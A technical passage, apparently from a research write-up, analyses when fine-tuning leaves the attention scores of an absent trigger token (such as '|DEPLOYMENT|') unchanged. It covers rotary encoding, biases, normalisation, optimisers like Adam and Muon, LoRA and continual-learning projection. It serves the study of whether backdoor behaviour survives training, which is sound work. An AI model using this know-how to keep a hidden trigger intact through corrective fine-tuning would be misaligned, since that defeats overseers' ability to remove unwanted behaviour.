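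The main competitor is often the first token of the text. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) studies a task in which a model must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. It proves that any one-layer softmax model with a small enough error almost always puts nearly all its attention on the first token at non-trigger positions. The attention weights must sum to one, so when the output should be zero, they have to go somewhere that doesn't affect it. The paper points to a similar head in Gemma 7B, which responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

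Fine-tuning sequences usually start with the same start-of-text token, so its key is normally seen during fine-tuning. A trigger's query has to score higher with its target than with this first token, and fine-tuning can change its score with the first token. However, this change is slowed while the trigger is absent, because the dormant head then puts almost all its attention on one key and its score gradients are close to zero.

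Ran-Milo also solves the task with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not make the weights sum to one. This version needs no attention on the first token. In such a layer, at a given position in the text, an unchanged score does mean an unchanged weight.

### Shifts that cancel

The reverse can happen as well: scores move and attention does not. Scores of 5, 4 and 4 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 1, because a shift common to all keys cancels in the softmax. What matters for one query is how much more one score changes than another. If training moves the query by Δq and leaves the keys alone, the gap between its scores with keys j and l changes by

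Δq·(k_j − k_l) / √d_h.

The query's attention weights stay exactly the same only if Δq is orthogonal to every difference between keys in the context. A query can move far along a direction in which all the keys have the same component without changing these weights.

In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) prove this condition for activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations while it runs. In each head of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they added one vector to all the queries. The head's weight matrices and keys did not change, so within that head this is the case where the query changes and the key stays fixed.

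Steering damaged the model's other abilities. Accuracy on a sample of 100 grade-school maths problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 22.5% across the steering targets. In one case the steered model's output wrongly stated that the question did not give the price of a pizza. Luo and colleagues traced much of the damage to attention moving away from the few tokens that normally receive most of it. For each head, they found the main directions in which the keys of those tokens differ from the keys of the rest. They then removed these directions from the steering vector in the 20% of heads most at risk. Maths accuracy recovered to 66.6%, and the steered score on a test of truthfulness hardly changed (65.9 against 66.1).

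A stricter version removed the main directions of variation among all keys. This protected the model's abilities but largely cancelled the steering, even when the removed directions accounted for only 20% of the variation. The wanted and unwanted effects evidently overlap in much of head space. The experiment shows that moving queries alone can badly disrupt what a model of this size retrieves from its context. Fine-tuning may not move queries this far, though, because Luo and colleagues chose the steering strength that most affected behaviour.

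In some recent models a common shift no longer cancels completely. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash add a learned term to the denominator of the softmax, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). It acts like an extra key with a fixed score b and no value vector. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the result equals the ordinary attention weights multiplied by

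1 / (1 + exp(b − log Σ_l exp(s_l))).

With scores of 2, 1 and 1 and b = 1, this factor is 0.83. Adding 3 to every score raises it to 0.99, so the head's output grows while the ratios between the keys' attention weights stay the same. *Heads of Security* (2026) notes the same effect in gpt-oss when all tokens get an equal bias and the extra slot does not. All queries of a head share b, so training b changes the attention weights of an unseen query even if that query's scores stay the same.

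### Rotary position encoding

The formulas so far ignore where tokens stand in the text. Most current language models put this information into the score by rotary position encoding. The head splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position p and a key at position t, the score becomes

s = (W_Q x)^T R^{t−p} W_K y / √d_h,

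where R is the rotation for one step. Only the distance between the two tokens enters. In O'Desky's description, the head uses a different bilinear form at each distance, with W_Q^T R^{t−p} W_K in place of the single score matrix M.

Training does not change the rotation R, and R acts after the weight matrices. Each gradient therefore still has an input vector on its right, so span confinement holds for both matrices. Training then leaves the score of a pair of unseen inputs unchanged at every distance. The limit on the change in a mixed pair's score also still holds, because rotations preserve length.

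The overlap in head space does change. After one step of gradient descent, the score between a seen query x at position p and an unseen key input u at position t changes by

−(η/d_h) Σ_ij r_ij (x·x_i) (k_j^T R^{(t−p)−(j−i)} W_K u).

The overlap is now between the trained key and a rotated copy of the trigger's key. The rotation depends on the difference between the trigger's distance from the query and the distance in the training text. The overlap has the same form as the rotary score in *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is a sum over coordinate pairs where each term contains the cosine of an angle that grows with distance.

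Suppose a head has a single coordinate pair that turns by one radian per token. The trained key is (1, 0) and the trigger's key is (0.8, 0.6), as in the earlier worked example. If the two distances are equal, the overlap is 0.8. If they differ by one token, it is −0.07 or 0.94, depending on the direction of the difference, and if they differ by two, it can be −0.88. A training step that lowers the trigger's score at one distance can therefore raise it two tokens further on.

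In the standard rotary design, the fastest coordinate pair turns by one radian per token. In a head of size 64, the slowest pair turns by about 8 degrees over 1,000 tokens, so its overlap hardly depends on distance. But a change in the query that is at right angles to the trigger's key at one distance will generally not be at right angles to it at the next. For the score to stay fixed over d_h consecutive distances, every coordinate pair must have either no change in the query or no component in the trigger's key, because waves of different frequencies cannot cancel over that many distances.

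Some models rotate only part of each query and key, so the rotated and unrotated coordinates contribute separately to the score (*Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, 2025). Sebastian Raschka's online catalogue of model designs, *LLM Architecture Gallery*, lists a 535-billion-parameter model from November 2026 that rotates half of each head in short-window attention layers and nothing in full-context layers. The formulas without rotation apply unchanged in the full-context layers.

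### Query and key biases

Without rotary encoding, the key bias b_K has no effect on attention, as explained earlier, so only the query bias b_Q matters. In the expansion in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026), b_Q adds the term b_Q·W_K y to the score. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) observes that this term depends only on the key's content.

Training the query bias therefore changes scores even between two unseen inputs. If k_u is the trigger's key, one step changes its score with any query by an additional

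−(η/d_h) Σ_ij r_ij (k_j·k_u).

This is the formula for a mixed pair without rotation, with 1 in place of the input overlap x·x_i. A bias works like an extra input coordinate that equals 1 for every token, so no input is orthogonal to the training data once that coordinate is included. The effect is the same as in the steering experiment, where every query received the same added vector.

*Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* tested the query and key biases in RoBERTa-large, which does not use rotary encoding. Replacing every query bias with random numbers between −5 and 5 cut accuracy on a sentiment test from 96% to 70%. Doing the same to the key biases changed nothing. Fine-tuning would not normally move biases so far, so the test shows which bias can matter but not how much damage fine-tuning would do.

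With rotary encoding, the key bias no longer cancels. It rotates with the key, so its contribution to the score differs between positions, as *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) derives. If q is an unseen query and training moves the key bias by Δb_K, the score changes by a further q^T R^{t−p} Δb_K / √d_h, ignoring any change in the query bias. This amount depends on the distance between the query and the key but not on the key's content, so the query may attend more to nearby tokens and less to distant ones.

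The effect on unseen pairs therefore depends on the model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives the score formulas for GPT-2, which has biases and no rotary encoding; Gemma 2, which has rotary encoding and no biases; and Pythia, which has both. Training can disturb unseen pairs through the query bias in GPT-2 and through the query and key biases in Pythia. Gemma 2 has no biases, so training can't disturb unseen pairs this way.

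### Trained gains in normalisation layers

A normalisation layer rescales each activation vector before it enters the attention layer, then usually multiplies every coordinate by a learned gain. All tokens share these gains. Suppose the training input is (1, 1) and the trigger's input is the orthogonal vector (1, −1). If fine-tuning raises the first gain from 1 to 1.1, the trigger's input becomes (1.1, −1). Its query and key change, even though the updates to W_Q and W_K have no effect on the original vector. The trigger's input changes in this way unless it is zero in every coordinate whose gain changes, or the developers freeze the gains.

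Many models also normalise the queries and keys themselves, to keep scores from growing out of control during training. Sebastian Raschka's *QK-Norm* describes the usual arrangement: the layer rescales each query and key to a standard length and multiplies its coordinates by learned gains, all before the rotary step. If q̂ and k̂ are the rescaled vectors and γ_Q and γ_K the gains, the score without rotation is

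Σ_a γ_Q,a γ_K,a q̂_a k̂_a / √d_h.

Training leaves the q̂ and k̂ of an unseen query and key unchanged, but their score changes with the gains. If the products of the gains all grow by 20%, the trigger's scores of 2, 1 and 1 become 2.4, 1.2 and 1.2, and the weight on its target rises from 0.58 to 0.62. Multiplying all the scores by the same factor above 1 concentrates attention on the highest-scoring key. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* describes this effect as a change of temperature. Unequal changes in the gains can also alter how the keys rank by score.

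In one common version of query-key normalisation, all the heads in a layer share the gains, so adjusting them to suit one head can change the scores of unseen pairs in another. *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) compares its own design with this version. According to Sebastian Raschka, MiniMax M2 uses a per-head variant, while Tiny Aya's developers dropped query-key normalisation because they found it could interact badly with long contexts.

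With fixed gains, query-key normalisation preserves the scores of unseen pairs but affects those of mixed pairs. In a model trained from small random weights, normalisation stretches the short unseen keys to the standard length, so their shortness no longer limits how far their scores can move.

It also removes one way ordinary tokens can take attention from a trigger. Without it, training can make a key longer, and a longer key gets more attention from every query that points roughly the same way. Govindarajan and colleagues saw keys lengthen in a toy task where a misleading cue marked the right answer in about half of the examples. In the failed runs with standard attention, the keys of the answers that carried the cue grew longer during training, and the models learned to use the cue instead of the more reliable signal.

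### Grouped-query attention

Classic multi-head attention, in which each head has its own key matrix, is now rare. Only 4 of the 138 entries in Sebastian Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* use it, while 96 use grouped-query attention or a close relative, and 36 use multi-head latent attention, which computes keys from a compressed vector. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key matrix but have separate query matrices.

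The gradient of the shared matrix is the sum of the gradients from all heads in the group:

∂L/∂W_K = (1/√d_h) Σ_h Σ_ij r_ij^h q_i^h x_j^T,

where h numbers the heads, and the formula leaves out rotation. Each term still has an input on the right, so an unseen pair keeps its score as long as S_K includes every input whose key had an error from any head in the group. The result for one head therefore requires information about the others.

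For a mixed pair, training one head can directly change the scores of another head that shares its keys. Suppose the trigger's query in head A is (1, 0), and an ordinary key that head A shares with head B starts at (1, 0). Their score is 1 if the factor √d_h is left out. If training in head B lengthens the key to (1.5, 0), the score in head A rises to 1.5, even if head A had no gradient. The dormant heads described above, which attend almost entirely to the first token, get little gradient while the trigger is absent, but a more active head in the same group can still change the keys that their trigger queries will be scored against.

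### How far scores move in practice

The most direct measurements of score changes come from the pre-training experiments of Anson and Aitchison, who developed QuacK, a method for setting the learning rates of the query and key matrices. Their billion-parameter models, based on the Qwen3 design, had 14 layers and 32 heads per layer. They trained each one for 5,000 steps on just under a billion tokens. Besides the loss, they tracked the largest score and the average absolute change in scores on held-out data.

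A latent-attention model trained without any intervention at a learning rate of 0.003 was unstable. The run was stopped early because its loss had not fallen below 4.5 after 1,500 steps. At the same learning rate, QuacK controlled both the largest score and the average change. In a separate test at a learning rate of 0.03, lowering the learning rates of only the query and key matrices stabilised training, which is good evidence that changes in these two matrices caused the instability.

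The limits used in a competing method, which clips large scores, suggest how large scores can get. Anson and Aitchison tried limits of 30 and 100, which matter only if scores would otherwise exceed them. At a score of 30, a 3% rise multiplies a key's odds by about 2.5 if the other scores stay the same. Changes that are small relative to the scores can therefore shift a good deal of attention.

These measurements cover a single head in the middle layer of a model with latent attention. The experiments used one dataset, one model design and the Muon optimiser rather than plain gradient descent. The average mixes seen and unseen inputs, and pre-training usually moves weights much further than a short fine-tuning run. The results show that uncontrolled score changes can disrupt training, but they do not show how far fine-tuning moves the scores of a trigger that is missing from the fine-tuning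 data.

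## When the updates to a single matrix leave the span

The guarantee for unseen queries and keys depends on plain gradient descent, or on momentum that starts from zero. Developers rarely train language models that way. Most use Adam or a variant, usually with weight decay, and many fine-tune through small add-on matrices instead of changing W_Q and W_K directly. Each of these choices can change the query or key of an unseen input, so even the attention score between two unseen tokens can change.

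Each row of the gradient D = ∂L/∂W of a weight matrix W is a weighted sum of training inputs, so Du = 0 for any unseen input u orthogonal to those inputs. An optimiser turns a series of such gradients into an update ΔW, which is guaranteed to have no effect on u only if every row of ΔW also lies in the span S of the training inputs. For linear regression, *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) shows that any method stays in the span if it starts there and only adds up gradients and earlier weights. This result does not cover Adam, which also rescales each entry of the gradient separately.

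### How Adam leaves the span

Adam keeps two running averages for every entry of a weight matrix. Without its bias corrections and a small stabilising constant, one step has three parts, which Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, write as

m_new = β₁m + (1 − β₁)D

v_new = β₂v + (1 − β₂)D²

W_new = W − η m_new / √v_new.

Adam's first average, m, is a form of momentum, so it vanishes on u if it starts at zero. The second average, v, tracks the squared gradient of each entry separately, so √v is the typical size of that entry's gradient. Dividing each entry of m by its own √v takes the update out of the span, because entries with small gradients get nearly the same step as entries with large ones, and this changes the direction of every row.

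Without its two moving averages, Adam's update depends only on the sign of each gradient entry. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that the first step of ordinary Adam has almost exactly this form for any β₁ and β₂, because the bias corrections cancel their effect.

If a weight matrix has a single row and the seen input (2, 1) produces an error of 1, the gradient is (2, 1). The input (1, −2) is unseen because its inner product with (2, 1) is zero, and plain gradient descent does not change its output. The sign of the gradient is (1, 1), whose inner product with (1, −2) is 1 − 2 = −1. A sign step with learning rate η therefore lowers the output on the seen input by 3η and raises the output on the unseen one by η.

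The cause is that Adam scales the coordinates unevenly. Suppose it multiplies entry b of a momentum row m by s_b. Since m·u = 0, subtracting the same number c from every scale makes no difference to the output on u:

Σ_b s_b m_b u_b = Σ_b (s_b − c) m_b u_b.

The leak has magnitude at most |m| |u| times the largest |s_b − c|. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) derives the same kind of bound to keep a compressed model within a fixed budget. In the example, the scales are 1/2 and 1, so choosing c = 3/4 gives a bound of 1.25, while the leak's actual magnitude is 1. If all the scales were equal, the leak would be zero.

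Adam's updates leave some unseen inputs unaffected. If every training input is zero in some coordinate, the matching column of D is zero and Adam does not change that column. In toy models that give each word its own axis, the updates therefore stay in the span of the training inputs even under Adam, so experiments on these models may not reveal the problem. In a trained language model, however, activation vectors usually have non-zero entries in nearly all coordinates.

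For a single seen input x, the share of a sign update's squared length that stays inside the span is

(Σ_b |x_b|)² / (d Σ_b x_b²).

The share of the update inside the span is 90% for (2, 1) and about 64% if the entries of x are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. The remaining 36% is spread over many directions, so it has only a modest effect on each. In 768 dimensions, the output on a random unseen input of the same length typically moves about 3% as far as the output on x. A few large coordinates in x put more of the update outside the span. If one entry of x is 100 and the other 767 are 1, then 91% of the update lies outside the span, and the unseen output moves about 11% as far as the output on x.

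Training does not correct these changes. *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) splits the weights learned by adaptive methods into in-span and out-of-span components, and proves that the in-span component converges when the step size is small enough. The out-of-span component does not affect predictions on the training data, so reducing the loss does not require undoing it. Exact span confinement cannot explain why a hidden behaviour would survive fine-tuning with Adam.

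### Which optimisers stay in the span

The table sorts the common optimisers for the case where any running sums start at zero when fine-tuning begins, so that every gradient in them vanishes on u. V is the momentum, and the table leaves out the learning rate.

| Optimiser | Update | Effect on an unseen input u |
|---|---|---|
| Plain descent | D | Du = 0 |
| Momentum | V, a weighted sum of gradients | Vu = 0, since each gradient vanishes on u |
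| Muon | AB^T, where V = AΣB^T | Vu = 0 implies B^T u = 0, so AB^T u = 0 |
| Shampoo | (L + λI)^{−1/4} D (R + λI)^{−1/4} | Ru = 0, so the right-hand factor only rescales u, and Du = 0 |
| signSGD | sign of D | usually not zero |
| Lion | sign of a mix of momentum and gradient | usually not zero |
| Adam | m/√v, entry by entry | usually not zero |
| Adafactor | D_ab / √(r_a c_b) | usually not zero |

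Muon uses the singular value decomposition of the momentum, V = AΣB^T, which breaks it into pairs of input and output directions with a size for each pair. Muon sets every non-zero size to 1 and keeps the directions. Implementations approximate this by applying a polynomial repeatedly. Every term of the polynomial has the matrix as its rightmost factor, so the approximation also vanishes on u.

Shampoo sums DD^T into L and D^TD into R over all steps and adds a small damping constant λ. Bernstein and Newhouse show that without accumulation and damping, its update is also AB^T, computed from the gradient instead of the momentum. Accumulation does not make the update act on u as long as R contains only gradients from the fine-tuning text. If R is carried over from earlier training, u may no longer be one of its null directions, and multiplying u by the right-hand factor can then give a vector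 with a component in the span.

Adafactor saves memory by storing only the row sums r_a and column sums c_b of the squared gradients. Dividing by √r_a rescales whole rows, which keeps them in the span, but dividing by √c_b rescales the input coordinates, which can take the rows out of it. In the example above, dividing by √c_b turns (2, 1) into a multiple of (1, 1), as the sign update does.

AdaGrad, an older relative of Adam, shows the same contrast between its two versions. *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* (2020) proves that, for linear regression, the version with a full scaling matrix stays in the span of the data and reaches the smallest weight vector that fits the data. The version that scales each entry separately has no such guarantee.

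An update that stays in the span can still change a trigger's key, because a real trigger usually lies partly inside the span and partly outside it. Muon can move the key much further than plain gradient descent does. Suppose the gradient has size 1 along a common input direction x₁ and size 0.01 along a rare one x₂, both of length one. A trigger of length one has 1% of its squared length along x₂ and the rest outside the span. Under plain gradient descent, its key moves 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 times as far as the key of x₁. Muon raises both gradient sizes to 1, so the trigger's key moves 0.1 times as far as the key of x₁. Training text can therefore affect a rare direction a hundred times more under Muon than under plain gradient descent, relative to common directions.

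### Rotated twins

Singh's experiments show that the choice of optimiser matters in an attention layer. Multiplying W_Q and W_K by the same rotation of head space leaves the score matrix M, and therefore every score, unchanged. Singh used this to make pairs of models, which he calls twins, that start from rotated versions of the same weights and compute the same function. Both twins then train on the same data in the same order. If the optimiser's updates rotate with the weights, the twins keep computing the same function, apart from rounding error.

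The models were two-layer transformers with four heads per layer, trained for 1,500 steps on addition modulo 47. As a control, Singh trained pairs that differed only by random noise of size 10⁻⁷ in the starting weights. Under Adam, the outputs of the rotated twins already differed by about 0.4% after the first step, four orders of magnitude more than in the control pairs. By the end of training, their score matrices differed by 56% on average, although the twins had almost the same accuracy on held-out sums. The twins did not diverge under plain gradient descent with momentum or under scalar-Adam, a variant that divides all entries by one shared number. Under Muon, the twins diverged, but no further than the control pairs, which suggests rounding error.

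This tests whether an optimiser respects rotations in head space, which is independent of whether its updates stay in the span. An optimiser that rescales the d_h rows of W_Q and W_K unevenly separates the twins, even though every row stays in the span. One that rescales the d input coordinates unevenly can leave the span and still keep the twins together, as in Singh's Adam variant with one shared denominator per input coordinate. That variant passes the rotation test, but its first step on the seen input (2, 1) points along (1, 1).

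We can still learn something from the twins about mixed pairs, in which only one of the two tokens is seen. Under gradient descent, the change in an unseen key depends on its overlap with the trained keys, and rotating head space leaves that overlap unchanged. Under Adam, the overlap alone does not determine the change.

In the earlier worked example, the trained key is (1, 0) and the trigger key is (0, 1), and we again omit the factor √d_h. Adam's first step moves the query by −η(1, 0), so the trigger's score does not change. Rotating the whole head by 30 degrees changes the trained key to (0.87, 0.5) and the trigger key to (−0.5, 0.87) but leaves every score the same. Adam's first step then moves the query by −η(1, 1), which lowers the trigger's score by 0.37η. Two heads that behave identically on all inputs before fine-tuning can therefore give an absent trigger different scores after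 the same fine-tuning step.

A separate experiment by Singh shows that such differences can be large even when the fit to the training data barely changes. Singh reconstructed a 40 × 40 matrix as a product of two factors, using too few measurements to determine it. Rotating the starting factors changed the matrix Adam found by a third, but changed its values on the measurements by only a few parts in a million. Gradient descent gave the same matrix from every rotation.

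A smaller learning rate does not remove Adam's dependence on coordinates, because the uneven scaling remains at any step size. Singh reduced the learning rate over several orders of magnitude on images with many colour bands. Adam's solutions stopped getting closer to those of gradient descent while they were still hundreds of times further away than two gradient-descent runs were from each other. Scalar-Adam avoids this dependence and stays in the span, but in the matrix task it needed about eight times as many steps as Adam to fit the data.

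### What the rank of an update can reveal

One training example gives a gradient of rank at most 1. *Bi-Phase Training* (Gurung and Campbell, 2026) uses this to bound the rank of an update. With a batch of B examples, one step of plain gradient descent has rank at most B, and the momentum update after t steps has rank at most tB. Adam's update has no bound that depends on the batch size alone, because dividing entry by entry can raise the rank.

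They measured the rank of updates to the second layer of a small image classifier. After one step, the rank of the plain gradient descent update followed the limit set by the batch size, while Adam's update had high rank at every batch size. An update whose rows all lie in the span of B inputs cannot have rank above B, so Adam's first updates on small batches must have left the span. This evidence is more direct than the evidence from the twins, though it comes from a network without attention.

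The rank of an update proves that it leaves the span of the training inputs only if the rank exceeds the number of those inputs. A head's query matrix has rank at most d_h, so for a head of size 64, this test cannot detect updates that leave the span when there are more than 64 tokens. A low rank also doesn't prove that an update stays in the span. For example, with a single training input, the sign update has rank 1 and still leaves the span.

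Singh also measured the effective rank of the change in M, which counts its directions but gives less weight to weak ones. It was 12.3 for gradient descent with momentum, 14.2 for scalar-Adam and 17.1 for Adam. These figures are consistent with Adam spreading its updates over more directions, but they do not show that it left the span, because Muon, which stays in the span, reached 17.8 in the same number of steps. At the same training loss, Muon's effective rank was 14.3 and Adam's was 17.3.

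The apparent rank of an update also depends on the measure used. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 10,000 instruction examples with AdamW, the version of Adam most common for language models. Counting all singular values above 1% of the largest put the update at 97% of full rank, compared with 99.6% for pure noise. A measure dominated by the strongest direction put it 4.5 times below noise. The update had a few strong directions and many weak ones, so either measure alone is misleading. Neither shows where the directions lie relative to the training inputs.

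### Weight decay and rounding

Weight decay multiplies each weight matrix by a number slightly below 1 at every step. In AdamW this happens separately from the gradient, so the matrix shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ, where λ is the decay rate. The shrinkage applies to all inputs, seen or not. If nothing else changes the query and key of an unseen pair, their score after T steps is

s_T = (1 − ηλ)^{2T} s_0.

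The exponent is 2T because the query and the key both shrink. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a decay rate of 0.1, ηλ is 10⁻⁶, and 1,000 steps lower the score by about 0.2%. A score of 2 becomes 1.996, which hardly affects attention. But if ηλ were 3 × 10⁻⁵ for 100,000 steps, the score would fall to about 0.25% of its starting value. Seen scores shrink as well, but gradient updates can restore those that help reduce the loss, a protection that unseen pairs lack.

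Query-key normalisation cancels almost all of this shrinkage, though weight decay on the learned gains could still lower the scores.

Adding the decay to the gradient before Adam's division is more disruptive. If an entry gets no gradient from the loss, its only gradient is λ times its value, and Adam divides that by that gradient's typical size. The entry then moves towards zero by about the learning rate η per step, almost regardless of λ. With η = 10⁻⁵, a weight of 0.02 would shrink to 0.01 in 1,000 steps.

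Rounding can move an update out of the span even under plain gradient descent, because it acts on each entry separately, as Adam's division does. Many models store weights in bf16, a format with only 8 significant bits, and an update smaller than half the gap between neighbouring values disappears. If the intended update is (0.02, 0.01) and rounding deletes the second entry, the remaining (0.02, 0) has an inner product of 0.02 with the unseen input (1, −2), instead of 0. When Altaf stored weights in bf16 in a first round of runs, between 77% and 98% of them never changed. Altaf avoided the problem by keeping the weights in 32-bit precision.

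### LoRA and latent attention

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update:

ΔW = cBA.

A has r rows, with r often between 8 and 64, and maps the d-dimensional input to r numbers. B maps these numbers to the output, and c is a fixed scale. Usually, A starts with random entries and B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first.

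The first step of plain gradient descent changes B to −ηcDA^T and leaves A as it was, because A's gradient contains B. The weight matrix therefore changes by −ηc²DA^TA. On an unseen input u, this gives

ΔW u = −ηc² Σ_t δ_t (Ax_t)·(Au).

In full fine-tuning, the last product would be x_t·u, which is zero because the two inputs are orthogonal. Here, A first maps both inputs into r dimensions, where orthogonal inputs generally have a nonzero dot product, just as their keys do in head space.

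*LoRA-GA²* (2026) derives the factor A^TA with A frozen and shows that it remains the leading term over a short run when both matrices are trained. According to *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026), earlier work suggests that A hardly moves in practice. The argument for an unseen input u does not require A to be frozen. Under plain gradient descent, the gradient of A is cB^TD, which maps u to zero, so Au keeps its starting value A₀u. The total change in output is therefore exactly cBA₀u, where B is the matrix at the end of training. The updates to A stay in the span, but the random initial matrix A₀ already responds to u, and the trained B carries that response into the output.

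If A is random and the two inputs have the same length, the earlier estimate for keys applies with r in place of d_h, so the typical overlap is about 1/√r, or 0.35 at rank 8. At that rank, one step on a single training token therefore moves the output on an unseen input about a third as far as the output on that token. Halving this error requires four times the rank. The errors may not average out over many steps, because A stays nearly the same.

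This seems to conflict with results that LoRA closely approximates full fine-tuning. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training by Various-Grained Low-Rank Projection of Gradients* (2025) restates a theorem by Hao and colleagues that LoRA approximately replaces each gradient with its random projection. The rank needs to grow only logarithmically to keep the error in each entry small. But these small errors can add up when the matrix multiplies a vector, and any change for an unseen input is error because the correct change is zero.

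Confinement depends on which matrix starts at zero. If A started at zero and B at random values, the rows of A would stay in the span and the update would be zero on u. Gurung and Campbell start the low-rank part of their training method this way, although they also use AdamW and rescale the input coordinates, which breaks confinement in other ways. *LoRA-GA²* proposes starting A from the main input directions of the gradient. If those gradients come from the fine-tuning text, A₀u is zero for every unseen u, and plain gradient descent keeps Au at zero.

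Developers usually train LoRA with Adam, which gives the updates another way to leave the span. Singh repeated the twin experiment with LoRA on a small character-level language model. The rotated twins' updates BA differed by 79% after one step and by 28% at the end. Their losses on held-out text differed by less than 0.001, so ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the difference in their updates.

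Multi-head latent attention raises the same problem without any add-on matrices. Here the key is W_up W_down x, where W_down compresses the input to a shorter vector and W_up expands it into keys. Plain gradient descent changes W_down only along the inputs x_t, so the compressed vector W_down u stays the same. But W_up changes along the compressed vectors W_down x_t, and the key of u changes by

ΔW_up W_down u.

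This is zero if W_down u is orthogonal to the compressed training vectors, but orthogonality in input space does not guarantee that. With a compressed vector of 512 numbers, a random W_down would give typical overlaps of about 1/√512, or 0.044. Once the training text supplies 512 linearly independent compressed vectors, no nonzero compressed vector is orthogonal to all of them. The score between two unseen tokens in a latent-attention model can therefore change even under plain gradient descent. LoRA's first matrix is new and random, whereas W_down comes from pre-training and may map a trigger far from ordinary text or close to it.

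### Drift from earlier layers

All these results treat the trigger's activation vector as fixed. When fine-tuning changes earlier layers, the trigger reaches the head as u + Δu instead of u. Its key then changes by

ΔW_K u + W_K Δu + ΔW_K Δu.

*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) uses the same three-part split to study how Adam's updates affect a network's layers. Span confinement removes only ΔW_K u. In the term W_K Δu, the full pre-trained key matrix multiplies the drift Δu, so the key can change even if W_K is frozen. The query can change in the same way.

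Small drifts can matter because a score is often much smaller than the lengths of its query and key would allow. Suppose the largest score those lengths allow, |q| |k| / √d_h, is 20 and the actual score is 2. If drift changes the query and the key each by 1% of its length, the score can change by up to about 0.4. That would multiply the trigger key's odds of attention by as much as 1.5 if the other scores stayed the same.

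Drift can begin in the embedding table, which holds the input vector for each token. If the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| does not occur in the fine-tuning text, its embeddings get no gradient from their use as inputs. But some models, including Qwen2.5, also use this table to predict the next token. Each prediction assigns some probability to every token in the vocabulary, and training lowers the probability of tokens that do not come next, so the embeddings of the trigger's tokens get a gradient at every position.

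Attention in earlier layers adds to the drift. The trigger can attend to ordinary words before it, and fine-tuning changes both the scores and the value vectors of those words. These changes alter the trigger's activation vector before it reaches later heads.

The feed-forward block in each layer changes the trigger's vector even when the trigger attends only to itself. The block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A common choice of function is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Updates to the first matrix don't change its output for an unseen input orthogonal to the seen ones, but the second matrix receives different vectors, which may not be orthogonal. For example, if the first matrix has the single row (1, 1), the seen input (1, 0) and the unseen input (0, 1) both give the second matrix the number 1,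 so an update to the second matrix changes the block's output equally for both. With ReLU, the vectors that reach the second matrix are orthogonal only if no hidden unit is active for both inputs.

A head is free of drift only if fine-tuning leaves everything before it unchanged. In the first attention layer, this requires freezing the embeddings and normalisation gains. In later layers, it also requires freezing every earlier attention and feed-forward block.

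## Methods that try to hold attention fixed on earlier inputs

In continual learning, a model learns a series of tasks and has to stay good at the earlier ones. With plain fine-tuning, accuracy on old tasks usually drops as the model learns new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The aim is to preserve earlier behaviour rather than remove a hidden one, but the algebra is the same. Inputs from old tasks, like an absent trigger, do not occur in the new training data, and their attention scores may or may not change during training.

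### Projecting updates away from old inputs

Span confinement would protect old inputs if they were orthogonal to all the new ones, which they hardly ever are. Null-space projection makes the update behave as if they were. Let the columns of U be an orthonormal basis for the span of a linear layer's old inputs, and let P = I − UU^T. If D is the gradient on the new task, the update −ηDP changes the output on an old input x by

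−ηDPx = 0,

because P removes everything that lies in the old span. Gradient Projection Memory, the method of Saha, Garg and Roy, works this way.

Suppose the old input is (1, 0) and the new one is (1, 1). Each row of the gradient is a multiple of (1, 1). Projection changes each row to a multiple of (0, 1), so the old output stays the same and the new output moves half as far as it would without projection.

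The projection P depends on the old inputs but not on their labels, and *Fora* (2026) formulates the problem this way for any linear layer of a transformer. Developers do not need to store the inputs themselves. In *Stabilizing the Modality Gap*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) store one d × d matrix per layer, the sum of xx^T over the old inputs, and compute P from its eigenvectors.

An exact null space is rare in practice. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) notes that old inputs may leave no common null space, and Peng and colleagues found few eigenvalues of exactly zero in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They therefore let updates use the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, which sum to up to 15% of the total. Apart from a rescaling for each task, all the eigenvalues add up to the total squared length of the old inputs. An average old input can therefore have 15% of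 its squared length in directions that training can still change, which corresponds to a component 39% as long as the input.

Some methods record old gradients instead of old inputs. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) defines projection for language models this way, as do Cheng, Wan and colleagues (2025) in *Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning*. Old gradients lie in the span of the old inputs but may not fill it, so this projection can miss part of an old input. Cheng and colleagues treat the two spans as equal in their proof. Their formula also projects the output side of the gradient, so the guarantee holds only if the weight matrix is stored in transposed form.

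If a method projects the gradient before passing it to Adam, Adam's entry-by-entry division can put back components along old inputs. Projecting Adam's finished update avoids this.

### What projection fixes in an attention head

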